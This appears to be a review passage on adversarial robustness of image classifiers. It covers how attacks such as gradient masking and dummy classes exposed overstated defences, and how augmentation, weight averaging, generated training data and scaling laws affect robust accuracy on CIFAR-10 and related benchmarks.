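In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its authors' code and measured accuracies under AutoAttack of 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. They then checked whether the attack was strong enough by replacing the network's final layer with one built so that every picture has an adversarial example nearby. A good attack should find all of these examples, but the attack from the original evaluation found only 60%.

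In their own attack on CIFAR-10, PGD with 500 steps left 54.0% accuracy. They then built adversarial examples on a copy of the network that took a simple average instead of using CrossMax, and tested them on the real defence. Accuracy fell to 32.6%, so CrossMax had been masking the gradient and making the defence look more robust than it was. Averaging over the random noise lowered accuracy to 27.5%, and more steps, more noise draws and a different loss lowered it to 11.3%. The best combination of attacks left 10.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100.

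Zhang and colleagues used only 100 test pictures, so the 11% figure has a margin of error of about ±6 points, far too small to explain a drop of 51 points. The result also weakens recognisable gradients as evidence of robustness. Robust networks often have them, but so did this network and ME-Net.

### Dummy classes

Defences with dummy classes exploit the goal of standard attacks. The developer doubles the number of outputs by giving each class a dummy partner, such as "dummy cat" for "cat". The model is trained to label clean images of cats "cat" and attacked ones "dummy cat". At test time, the program treats both answers as "cat".

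AutoAttack is designed to push the score of the correct label below the highest of the other scores. Suppose a clean picture has scores of 5 for "cat", 4 for "dummy cat" and 1 for "dog". Training has made it easiest to do this by raising "dummy cat" above "cat", so the attack might end with scores of 3, 6 and 2. This meets the attack's goal, but the program's output is still "cat" because "dummy cat" counts as "cat". To cause a real error, the attacker has to get "dog" above both cat scores, for example with scores of 3, 3.5 and 4.

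Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, designed an attack that lowers both scores at the same time and puts more weight on whichever is currently higher. The table shows robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 for three training methods combined with dummy classes.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, new attack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, new attack |
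|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 58.6% | 29.5% | 25.2% | 10.6% |
| MART | 50.2% | 39.8% | 27.4% | 17.3% |
| Consistency training | 57.2% | 31.3% | 25.7% | 14.2% |

MART and consistency training are variants of adversarial training. On the first CIFAR-10 model, the new attack did better after three steps than AutoAttack did after all 4,900 of its steps. More computation could not have fixed AutoAttack here, because it was optimizing the wrong objective. Tramèr and colleagues had described this kind of failure in 2020, explaining that even a perfect search fails if a higher loss does not mean a more successful attack.

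RobustBench's three rules would not exclude a network with dummy classes, because it is deterministic, has ordinary gradients and contains no optimisation loop. The defence retains some robustness because these networks were also trained on adversarial examples, but its robust accuracy of 29.5% is well below the 44.0% that Mądry's model kept under AutoAttack. The developers gained clean accuracy, reaching 88.8%, but gave up more robustness for it than the AutoAttack score showed.

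### When one defence falls, related ones may follow

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested whether a developer can protect a system by keeping its exact defence secret. They built adversarial examples on one defended system and tried them on others of the same family. The attacker could not see the target's defence or query the target.

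The clearest result is for purifiers, which clean up a picture before an ordinary classifier labels it. Some blur or compress the picture, and others use a diffusion model. At a budget of 4/255, adversarial examples built through one diffusion purifier fooled systems with other purifiers 80.4% of the time on average. However, every system used the same classifier, so the attacker knew a large part of the target exactly. Wang and colleagues reply that a shared classifier does not guarantee success, because examples built through weak purifiers did much worse against diffusion purifiers.

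They also found that adversarial examples transferred between adversarially trained classifiers, even ones with different designs. The 80.4% figure does not apply to these classifiers, which are harder to attack. To account for this, the researchers divided the success rate of transferred examples by that of a direct white-box attack on the same target. If transferred examples fool the target on 20% of pictures and the direct attack fools it on 40%, the ratio is 0.5. Croce and colleagues had already seen strong transfer between the robust models in RobustBench.

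Wang and colleagues also point out that tests of transfer can overrate an attack. These tests often use a budget of 16/255 and count any wrong label as a success, but a change that large may damage the picture enough to confuse any model, whether or not the models share a weakness. They therefore used the smaller budget for their main test, ran further tests in which the attack had to produce a particular wrong label, and counted only pictures that every system had labelled correctly before the attack.

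### A standard test or a tailored one?

A standard test makes results comparable. Adaptive attacks take a lot of time, and RobustBench's maintainers point out that nobody can standardise them, because each one is different by definition. The results of an adaptive attack also depend on its designer's skill and effort. AutoAttack applies the same test to every model, and RobustBench's maintainers run it themselves instead of relying on the developers' figures.

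AutoAttack, the standard test, has worked well for models trained with ordinary adversarial training. In 2021 the top-ranked CIFAR-10 model had 66.58% accuracy under AutoAttack and 66.56% under the strongest attack tried on it. The accuracy of Mądry's much-studied model differed by 0.03 percentage points between the two strongest known attacks.

The main argument for adaptive attacks is that standard tests can miss weaknesses in new kinds of defence. Tramèr and colleagues needed a different strategy for almost every one of their thirteen targets, and concluded that the process cannot be automated. On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack fooled "Ensemble everything everywhere" on 52% of images, while an attack tailored to that defence fooled it on more than 85%. Developers may also design defences around a fixed public test, deliberately or not. RobustBench's maintainers recognise this danger and call standardised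 and adaptive tests complementary. They invite outside attacks, and list both the AutoAttack accuracy and the lowest accuracy found by any method.

An AutoAttack score is therefore good evidence of robustness for a plain network whose developers changed only the training data or the details of adversarial training. It is much weaker evidence for a defence that adds randomness, preprocessing, an unusual way of combining outputs, or extra classes. Evaluations of these defences should include an attack on the complete system, using a loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to causing a real error.

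### What to ask of a reported figure

Besides the threat model and the number of test pictures, a paper should report how strong its attack was. In *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2019) reported 54.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with seven steps, for a network that combines predictions from several crops of each picture. With 20 steps, accuracy was 50.3%. A paper should therefore show that more steps and more random starts barely change the result. When Tramèr and colleagues doubled the number of steps to 200 and used ten random starts against one of the thirteen defences, accuracy fell by only one more point.

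A graph of accuracy against the budget is also useful, because accuracy has to fall to the level of guessing or below once the attacker can erase the picture. Testing the same network without the new component helps show how much that component adds. One of the thirteen defences blended each input with other pictures before classifying it, and the paper that proposed it reported about 57% accuracy under its own adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 43.9%. The underlying adversarially trained network had 42.5% without any blending.

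Other researchers need access to the model's weights and the adversarial examples, because attacks can contain mistakes too. The first version of Zhang and colleagues' report on "Ensemble everything everywhere" greatly overstated the success of their attack. Their program ran in several stages and measured each stage's change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original picture, so after ten stages a colour value could have moved by ten times the allowed 8/255. Fort, a co-author of the defence, found the error. Zhang and colleagues now save the finished adversarial examples to disk and use a separate program to test them against the original pictures and the unmodified defence.

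## Does ordinary image augmentation improve adversarial training?

Ordinary image augmentation improves adversarial training when training pictures are scarce. On CIFAR-10, pasting pieces of one picture into another during adversarial training raises robust accuracy by about three points, provided the developer also averages the network's weights over time. With hundreds of thousands of extra pictures, the gain mostly disappears. This seems to be because augmentation helps by reducing robust overfitting, which the extra pictures already remove.

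### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, developers usually train for as long as they can, because test accuracy rarely suffers. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that long adversarial training can reduce robust accuracy, which is accuracy on attacked pictures. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with PGD and cut the learning rate, the step size of gradient descent, at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on test pictures peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the network kept improving on attacked training pictures.

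Robust accuracy also fell during training on other datasets, from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 37.3% to 14.5% on ImageNet at a perturbation budget of 4/255. Lowering the learning rate more gradually made the accuracy curve smoother but reduced its peak. Wider networks had higher robust accuracy at both the peak and the end of training, but it still dropped a lot between the two.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, or keeping the weights from the best epoch. Rice and colleagues chose that epoch using 1,000 held-out training images instead of the test set. An 18-layer network chosen this way had 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% at the epoch that did best on the test set. With early stopping, they also got 57.7% from plain PGD training, slightly above the 56.6% reported for TRADES with the same network design and attack.

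They then tried the usual cures for overfitting on the 18-layer network, each at its best setting.

| Remedy | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, end of training |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| $\ell_2$ penalty on the weights | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| MixUp | 53.7% | 50.9% |

The augmentation methods Cutout and MixUp came closest to matching early stopping. Combining them with early stopping gained at most 0.4 points, which is too little to matter on 10,000 test images. Only extra unlabelled images gave a clear improvement. Several groups concluded that augmentation beyond simple cropping does not help adversarial training.

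### Cropping, patching and blending

Padding and cropping is the standard augmentation for CIFAR-10. The developer adds a four-pixel border on every side and cuts out a random 32 by 32 square, which shifts the content by up to four pixels. With mirror images included, this gives 162 versions of each picture. Rebuffi and colleagues measured 42.3% robust accuracy for a network trained without any augmentation and 53.7% with padding and cropping, so even this mild augmentation helps a great deal. Researchers disagree about whether more elaborate augmentation helps further.

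Cutout covers a random square of the picture with the average colour of the data set. CutMix fills the square with a piece of another training picture and divides the label by area. If a 16 by 16 piece of a dog picture covers a quarter of a cat picture, the label becomes 75% cat and 25% dog. MixUp blends two whole pictures and their labels,

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda)\, x_2, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_1 + (1-\lambda)\, y_2,$$

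where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A setting $\alpha$ controls its distribution. When $\alpha$ is small, $\lambda$ is usually close to 0 or 1, and one of the pictures dominates.

The developer augments the picture, then attacks the result and updates the weights. The budget of 8/255 therefore limits how far the attack can move from the augmented picture, which may be very far from the original. Rebuffi and colleagues also tried augmenting after the attack, but this worked significantly worse because pasting or covering a patch destroys part of the adversarial change.

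### Weight averaging

Rebuffi and colleagues suspected that augmentation had failed because researchers tested it without weight averaging. In this technique, the developer keeps a second set of weights $\theta'$ and updates it after every training step by

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta.$$

Training continues on $\theta$ as usual, but the finished classifier uses $\theta'$. With the paper's setting of $\tau = 0.999$, the average covers roughly the last 1,000 steps, or about ten epochs on CIFAR-10.

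Averaging the weights works much like averaging the predictions of many recent versions of the network. This helps most if the versions are equally good but make different errors. Under robust overfitting, each version is worse than the one before, so the average includes progressively worse versions. Rebuffi and colleagues therefore predicted that weight averaging would help more when an augmentation kept robust accuracy from falling, even if it did not raise the peak.

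They tested this with TRADES on a wide network with 36 million weights, trained for 400 epochs. They trained two networks per setting, chose the stopping point using 1,024 held-out images, and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack plus a further targeted attack. As predicted, MixUp without averaging kept robust accuracy level late in training but peaked lower than padding and cropping, while MixUp with averaging reached higher robust accuracy than padding and cropping. CutMix also prevented the late decline, but Cutout did not.

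With weight averaging, padding and cropping gave 54.44% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. CutMix raised this by 3.06 points and MixUp by only 0.91. On a network of 267 million weights, CutMix reached 60.07%, then the highest figure without outside data. Networks trained on generated images have since exceeded it. CutMix added 2.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.0 on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. It added only 0.5 on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. Many of these show several digits, so a pasted patch easily makes the image ambiguous.

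Gradient masking probably does not explain these results. For the largest network, accuracy under attack stopped falling after about 50 steps, and the gradient-free Square Attack found no further errors.

Further tests support the proposed mechanism. Rebuffi and colleagues took three snapshots from one CutMix run, all with similar robust accuracy. On average, each made 888 errors in 10,000 pictures that neither of the others made, so averaging could correct many errors. They also averaged the predictions of two separately trained CutMix networks and got 56.35% robust accuracy, 3.82 points more than one network alone. A single CutMix network without weight averaging therefore scored about 52.5%, below the 53.7% for padding and cropping. This agrees with Rice's finding that augmentation by itself does not beat early stopping.

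The last test varied $\tau$, which sets how far back the average reaches. CutMix kept improving as $\tau$ rose. Padding and cropping did best at $\tau = 0.9925$, which reaches back only about 130 steps, and got worse beyond that because longer averages included too many overfitted versions of the model.

### Why blending did worse than patching

MixUp worked best at $\alpha = 0.2$, when most blends look almost like one of the two original images, and its robust accuracy fell steadily as $\alpha$ rose. Cutout and CutMix worked best with squares 20 pixels wide, which cover 39% of the picture, so the size of the alteration can't explain why MixUp did worse. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that augmentation for robustness has to preserve low-level features such as edges and textures. Blending weakens these features across the whole image, while pasting a patch leaves them intact on both sides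 of the seam.

Weak edges are especially vulnerable to an attacker with a fixed budget. Suppose two neighbouring areas differ by 32 brightness steps. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 steps can darken the brighter side and brighten the darker one, which leaves a difference of 16. If MixUp first blends the picture half and half with a plain grey one, the difference starts at 16, and the same attacker can erase the edge completely. The network then has to learn from a picture that may have lost the evidence for its label.

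Rebuffi and colleagues found some support for this in RandAugment, which picks random operations from a list. When they trained networks with one operation at a time, inverting the colours left robust accuracy 5 to 7 points below the median. Posterizing, which reduces the number of brightness levels, left it up to 4 points below, and solarizing, which inverts only the bright areas, up to 2. Removing these three operations from the list raised RandAugment's robust accuracy from 55.46% to 56.51%. Adding CutMix to the shortened list gave 58.09%, slightly better than CutMix alone.

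### Diversity and hardness

Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, explain the results by two properties of an augmentation. Diversity is how many different versions of a picture the augmentation produces, and hardness is how difficult those versions are for the network to learn under attack. They found that more diversity can improve both clean and robust accuracy. More hardness raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy, and beyond a certain limit it lowers both. An earlier method, *AugMax* (2021), was also designed to combine the two properties.

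Li and Spratling designed a more varied form of cropping, Cropshift, and combined it with changes of colour and shape and with random erasing in a scheme called IDBH. In tests reported in *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023), the robust accuracy of a network trained with IDBH dropped by less than one point between its best and last epochs. With that paper's own training recipe there was no drop, and weight averaging still added about 0.7 points. Augmentation can therefore nearly eliminate robust overfitting without weight averaging, as Li and Spratling's title implies.

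The right augmentation hardness depends on the network, so *AROID* (2023) trains a second model to choose the augmentation for each picture during adversarial training. Its training favors versions that are varied and vulnerable to attack, but not so distorted that the classifier can't learn from them.

Tests of single operations give mixed support to the idea that more varied augmentation improves robustness. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) tested the operations in RandAugment on a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have far more pictures than others. Only changing the contrast helped when used alone. Solarizing and two automatic brightness corrections were clearly harmful alone, but including them in the full list improved robustness, which the paper attributes to the greater variety. However, Rebuffi and colleagues got better results by removing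 solarizing and two other operations, so variety does not always make up for a harmful operation. The results may differ because the rare classes in the 2024 tests had so few pictures, and variety should help more when pictures are scarce.

*Rethinking data augmentation for adversarial robustness* (2023) tested five augmentation methods and found that newer ones helped only when combined with classical operations such as flips and rotations, and made robustness worse when used alone. The results also depended strongly on how often the developer applied the augmentation, a setting that can easily differ between papers.

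Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022), in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, describe the trade-off with a bound from the theory of learning across different kinds of data:

$$e_{\text{test}} \le e_{\text{aug}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d + c.$$

Here $e_{\text{test}}$ is the error on test pictures, $e_{\text{aug}}$ is the error on augmented pictures, and $d$ measures how different the two kinds of picture are. The last term, $c$, is the lowest total error on both kinds that one network of the given design can have. More variety reduces overfitting, which lowers $e_{\text{aug}}$, but strong augmentation raises $d$. A larger network can lower $c$. The bound is only an upper limit on the test error, so it can't prove that a particular augmentation does harm.

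Addepalli and colleagues argue that $d$ matters more in adversarial training because attacks work on pixel values. Attacking a picture with altered colours produces a different pattern of changes from attacking the original. In their experiments, AutoAugment, a set of strong operations tuned for ordinary training, barely changed clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy from 50.0% to 48.1% on an 18-layer network and from 55.6% to 54.0% on a wide one.

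Their remedy, DAJAT, trains on one simply cropped copy of each picture and two AutoAugment copies, attacks all three, and penalises differences between the predictions. The simple and AutoAugment copies pass through separate batch normalisation layers, which rescale the network's intermediate values by their mean and spread, and only the layers for simple copies are used at test time. The two sets of layers learned different settings early in the network and similar ones deeper down, which fits the view that strong augmentation mainly disturbs low-level features. On CIFAR-100, DAJAT beat every RobustBench entry with the same network design. But the method also averages weights and deliberately perturbs them in training, so that ranking does not isolate the effect of augmentation.

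Rebuffi and colleagues found that AutoAugment with weight averaging raised robust accuracy by 1.2 points over padding and cropping. Addepalli's comparison also used weight averaging but showed a loss of 1.6 points on a wide network of similar size. Weight averaging alone therefore does not make every augmentation useful. The two groups trained with different attacks and learning-rate schedules, and either difference could affect how much overfitting there was for augmentation to prevent.

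### When there are already enough pictures

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with one million generated images added to CIFAR-10. Cropping and mirroring gave 63.35% robust accuracy, and no other scheme did better. Cutout reached 63.30%, IDBH 63.24%, RandAugment 63.12%, AutoAugment 62.86% and CutMix 62.81%. Five runs of the baseline varied by about 0.12 points, so Cutout and IDBH effectively tied with it. CutMix and AutoAugment are probably slightly worse.

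Wang and colleagues suggest that the value of augmentation may depend on implementation. Their data suggest that it may depend more specifically on the number of generated images used in training. Without generated images, robust accuracy fell by 9.1 points between the best and last epochs, but with 500,000 or more, it didn't fall at all. If CutMix helps mainly by preventing that fall, it would add little when training already uses that many generated images.

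Rebuffi and colleagues had already seen a similar pattern with 500,000 outside photographs. The table shows their results, with Wang's in the last row.

| Extra pictures | Network | Robust accuracy, cropping | Robust accuracy, CutMix | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 layers | 50.52% | 52.28% | +1.76 |
| None | Wide, 36 million weights | 54.44% | 57.50% | +3.06 |
| None | Wide, 267 million weights | 57.17% | 60.07% | +2.90 |
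| 500,000 photographs | Wide, 36 million weights | 63.05% | 62.06% | −0.99 |
| 500,000 photographs | Wide, 267 million weights | 65.88% | 66.56% | +0.68 |
| 1 million generated | Wide, 36 million weights | 63.35% | 62.81% | −0.54 |

Network size matters as well as the amount of data. With extra photographs, CutMix hurt the smaller wide network and helped the larger one. Without extra photographs, the 18-layer network gained the least robust accuracy and lost 2.6 points of clean accuracy. Rebuffi and colleagues explain that a small network lacks the capacity to learn from both the extra photographs and the augmented versions. Wang's group tested augmentation only on the smaller wide network, so their result doesn't rule out a benefit for larger ones. An earlier paper, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), reported 64.20% for generated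 images with CutMix and 63.58% without it.

That paper also explains why new pictures help more than altered ones. Each of 10,000 augmented pictures was matched to the most similar picture in CIFAR-10. Most of the matches were training pictures, whereas the matches for photographs from outside CIFAR-10 were spread across the training and test sets. Augmentation adds pictures close to those the network already has, while new photographs also cover the gaps between them.

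Most of these results would make sense if augmentation partly substituted for extra data, but only in networks large enough to use it. A single experiment could test this directly by varying the number of extra images, network size, training length and augmentation rate, with and without weight averaging.

### What the network forgets and what it memorises

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) attributes robust overfitting to the loss of features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, help a network tell cars and trucks from animals, but they also raise the score for "truck" on a picture of a car. Once the training loss is low, the network can reduce it further by ignoring wheels and relying on details that only cars have. The network then becomes less robust on new pictures.

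Wei and colleagues measured how much the network used the same features for different classes. On CIFAR-10, their index fell from 25.6 at the most robust epoch to 9.0 at the last one, while robust accuracy fell from 47.8% to 42.5%. At a budget of 2/255, where there is little robust overfitting, the index hardly changed. These results are correlational. They also prove, for a simple linear model, that training under a large enough budget discards shared features even though those features would help on new data.

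In the same model, soft labels, which give some probability to other classes, help to preserve shared features. But soft labels alone don't seem to explain why CutMix and MixUp stopped robust overfitting in Rebuffi's tests while Cutout, which keeps a single label, did not. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) softened every CIFAR-10 label by the same amount, and robust accuracy rose only from 51.8% to 52.0%. It rose to 54.0% when they kept the same average amount but softened the labels of difficult pictures most.

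Lee and colleagues trace robust overfitting to difficult pictures, meaning those the network often gets wrong during training. A network trained with the 5,000 hardest pictures classified up to 100% of them correctly under attack. A network trained without them got about 0% of them right, so the first had memorised them without learning anything that carried over. Removing the 10,000 hardest pictures from training raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4%, although clean accuracy fell from 87.2% to 84.7%. Removing the 10,000 easiest lowered robust accuracy to 49.7%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they changed the training set and saw the effect.

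Li and Spratling found that harder augmentation can improve robustness, but images that are difficult to begin with pose a different problem. They come back in much the same form in every epoch, so the network has time to memorise them. CutMix makes memorising harder by giving each image a different patch and label each time. If an augmentation removes the evidence altogether, there is nothing useful left to learn, which would explain why augmentation can be too hard.

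Memorisation therefore explains more of the augmentation results than soft labels do, but its link to CutMix is still an inference. Tracking robust accuracy on the hardest training pictures with and without CutMix could test that link. Another test could train with Cutout and labels as soft as CutMix's. If robust overfitting remained with this setup, soft labels could not be the reason CutMix prevents it.

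## How much do extra data, generated images and larger models add?

Extra training images raise robust accuracy much more than larger networks do, even if the images come from a generator that has seen only the original training set. On CIFAR-10, a wide network with 267 million weights reaches about 57% robust accuracy when trained on the 50,000 real images alone, and 71% with 50 million generated images and longer training. Replacing a network of 36 million weights with this larger one adds only about three points. Further gains need enormous amounts of computation, and people also misread some of the attacked images that the networks still get wrong.

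### Why robustness should need more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a problem with two classes and $d$ numbers per input. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

$$x = y\,\theta^* + \sigma z,$$

where $\theta^*$ is a fixed vector of length $\sqrt d$ and $z$ is Gaussian noise, independent in every entry. The noise level $\sigma$ is a small constant times $d^{1/4}$.

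A simple classifier averages $y_i x_i$ over $n$ training examples to get its weights $w$, then predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$. One example is enough for clean accuracy because the useful part of the score, $w \cdot \theta^*$, is about $d$, while the noise is about $\sigma^2 \sqrt d$, a small fraction of $d$.

An attacker can lower the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. With one example, each weight is mostly noise of size $\sigma$, so this reduction is about $0.8\,\varepsilon\sigma d$. Because $\sigma$ grows as $d^{1/4}$, the reduction grows as $d^{5/4}$ and exceeds the useful part of the score when $d$ is large. Averaging $n$ examples divides the noise in the weights by $\sqrt n$. To keep the useful part larger than the reduction, $n$ must therefore be around $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$.

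Schmidt and colleagues proved that this many examples suffice and that nearly as many are necessary. With fewer than a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d / \log d$ examples, no learning method gets noticeably above 50% robust accuracy on average, however large its network. This lower bound assumes that $\theta^*$ is random, so it has no structure for a method to exploit.

The theorem describes how the amount of data needed grows, not how many pictures CIFAR-10 needs. With $d = 3{,}072$, $\sigma = 4.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, one example gives a clean error of about 0.4% and a robust error of about 40%, but four examples are enough to bring the robust error below 1%. The result also depends on the kind of data. In another model from the same paper, every input value is +1 or −1, and a classifier that first rounds its inputs needs no more data for robust accuracy than for clean accuracy.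 Handwritten digits, which are almost black and white, resemble this case.

CIFAR-10 shows signs of a shortage of training data. Schmidt and colleagues trained a wide network with PGD until it classified nearly all training images correctly under attack, but it classified only 47% of test images correctly under attack.

### Half a million unlabelled photographs

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that the extra examples in Schmidt's model don't need labels, which are often the expensive part of a data set. Suppose a classifier trained on a few labelled examples is right about two thirds of new ones. If the developer uses its guesses as labels, the correct ones contribute $\theta^*$ to the average and the wrong ones $-\theta^*$. The average is then about $\theta^*/3$, which has the same direction as $\theta^*$, and the noise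 shrinks as the number of examples grows.

They applied this to CIFAR-10 with 500,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR-10 came from. A classifier picked the 50,000 most suitable pictures for each class, and the researchers removed any that were close to a test picture. An ordinary network labelled the rest. The researchers then used TRADES to train a new network on these 500,000 pictures and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures.

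Adversarial training with 500,000 extra pictures gave 62.5% robust accuracy, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES network. Clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. Ordinary training on the same pictures gave 96.4% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy, so the pictures improved robust accuracy only when combined with adversarial training. Returns diminished as the number of pictures grew, since 100,000 gave about half the gain of 500,000.

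On SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, training with 73,000 labelled images gave 75.3% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255. Adding 531,000 unlabelled images raised this to 86.0%. Using the true labels for those extra images gave 86.4%, so almost all of the benefit came from the images themselves.

### Training on generated pictures

80 Million Tiny Images was later withdrawn because it contained offensive pictures, and many tasks have no such collection. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) replaced the outside photographs with images from a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang and colleagues) used a newer diffusion model and the following recipe.

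1. Train the diffusion model on the 50,000 training pictures and their labels.
2. Ask it for pictures of each class, and use the requested class as the label.
3. For a set of one million, generate five million and keep the fifth that an ordinary classifier scores highest in each class. Larger sets skip this filter.
4. Fill each training batch with 30% real and 70% generated pictures, or 20% and 80% for the largest runs.
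5. Attack the whole batch and update the weights as in TRADES, with weight averaging.

An epoch here is still 50,000 images, so generated data does not make it longer. The table shows robust accuracy at the best epoch for a network with 36 million weights, trained for 400 epochs.

| Generated pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 54.37% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% |
| 1 million | 63.35% |
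| 5 million | 64.05% |
| 50 million | 64.53% |

Going from 1 million to 50 million generated images seems to add little, partly because training is short. In 400 epochs the network trains on only about 14 million generated images, so most of the 50 million go unused. With 20 million generated images, training for 2,400 epochs instead of 400 raised robust accuracy from 63.7% to 67.3%. Without generated images, training for 800 epochs instead of 400 lowered the best robust accuracy from 54.6% to 53.1%.

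The highest figure, 70.69%, came from training the network with 267 million weights for 2,000 epochs with 50 million generated images. The same network had reached 65.54% after 400 epochs with 1 million. Both the training length and the number of images increased, so the five-point gain can't be attributed to the images alone.

The quality of the generated images matters up to a point. Researchers usually measure it with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match. Wang and colleagues varied the quality by changing how many denoising steps the diffusion model takes. Five steps gave an FID of 35.5 and 57.8% robust accuracy, which was still higher than without generated images. Ten steps gave an FID of 2.5 and 62.8% accuracy, and twenty gave 1.8 and 63.4%.

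FID does not fully predict robustness. Gowal and colleagues compared two generators, and the one with the better FID (2.57 vs. 3.15) gave lower robust accuracy (58.2% vs. 60.7%).

### How can a generator trained on the same pictures help?

A generator's only information about cats comes from its training pictures and the assumptions built into its design. Schmidt's lower bound applies to every method that starts from the same examples, including one that trains a generator on them first, so generated data could not make up for a shortage of examples in that theoretical model. The large gains from generated images on CIFAR-10 therefore suggest that the 50,000 training pictures already contained enough information for more than 57% robust accuracy, and that direct adversarial training failed to extract it.

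Gowal and colleagues give conditions under which generated pictures are as good as real ones for training a network of unlimited capacity. The classifier that labels the pictures must be accurate on realistic ones, the generator must not produce pictures that are adversarial for that classifier, and it must have some chance of producing every kind of realistic picture. The generator can also produce many unrealistic pictures without breaking these conditions. A network of limited capacity would use some of its capacity on those, so for such a network the generator should also produce each kind of picture as often as it occurs in reality.

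In one experiment, researchers fitted a Gaussian distribution to the images of each class and drew new images from it. These were extremely blurry, but filling 20% of each batch with them still raised robust accuracy by 0.93 percentage points. Generated images can also help when their labels are imperfect. With labels from a classifier that was only 74% accurate, images from a diffusion model brought a network with 36 million weights to 58.2% robust accuracy, compared with 54.4% without generated images.

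They also checked whether the diffusion model was copying its training set, using a matching method like the one Rebuffi's group applied to augmented pictures. The closest match to a generated picture was a training picture in 29.3% of cases, a test picture in 29.2% and another generated picture in the rest. If the model were copying, its pictures would match training pictures far more often than test pictures.

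Some reported gains depend on outside data. On TinyImageNet, Wang and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 21.6% to 23.4% with a generator trained only on that data set, and to 31.3% with one trained on all of ImageNet. Most of the larger gain probably came from photographs that were not in the classifier's own training set.

Generated images can improve results on ImageNet, even though it already has 1.28 million real photographs. Gowal and colleagues gained only 0.86 points at a budget of 4/255, but in 2026 Huang and colleagues raised a pre-trained network from 49.4% to 54.3% by adding 4 million images from a newer generative model.

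### Using the generator's internal features

Huang and colleagues also trained the classifier with the diffusion model's intermediate features, which describe the content of the picture being denoised. During adversarial training, they gave the frozen diffusion model a slightly noisy version of the clean picture and gave the classifier the attacked version. They added a term to the loss that decreases as the classifier's features become more similar to the diffusion model's. The diffusion model is not needed at test time, so classification takes no longer.

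The extra term raised robust accuracy on all three data sets. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 72.0% for a vision transformer trained with 50 million generated images. It rose from 36.5% to 37.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 54.3% to 56.4% on ImageNet. The gain was largest without generated images, at 2.4 points on CIFAR-10, so the features and the images seem to supply some of the same information.

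Noise alone does not explain the benefit. When Huang and colleagues used features from a network trained to classify noisy pictures rather than to generate pictures, robust accuracy was 62.6%, below the 63.4% the recipe reached without any such features. They also doubt that picture quality is the main reason generated data works, partly because earlier research found generated pictures easier to classify than real ones.

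### A scaling law for adversarial training

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this approach can go. They trained eight wide networks, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality. To the results they fitted

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

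where $L$ is the loss on test pictures, counting both clean and attacked versions, $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training pictures. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows. $E$ is the loss that remains when both are infinite. $B$ and $E$ also depend on the FID of the pictures.

Training a network of size $N$ on $D$ images takes about $7{,}822\,ND$ operations, so with a fixed amount of computation, a larger network means fewer images. According to the formula, when the generated data is good, both should grow at nearly the same rate. With 100 times the computation, the network should be about nine times as large and the data set about eleven times as large.

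By this standard, Wang's best network was too large for its data. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights that reached 71.59%, almost a percentage point more than Wang's network with 267 million weights. A larger run with 500 million training samples reached 73.71% under AutoAttack.

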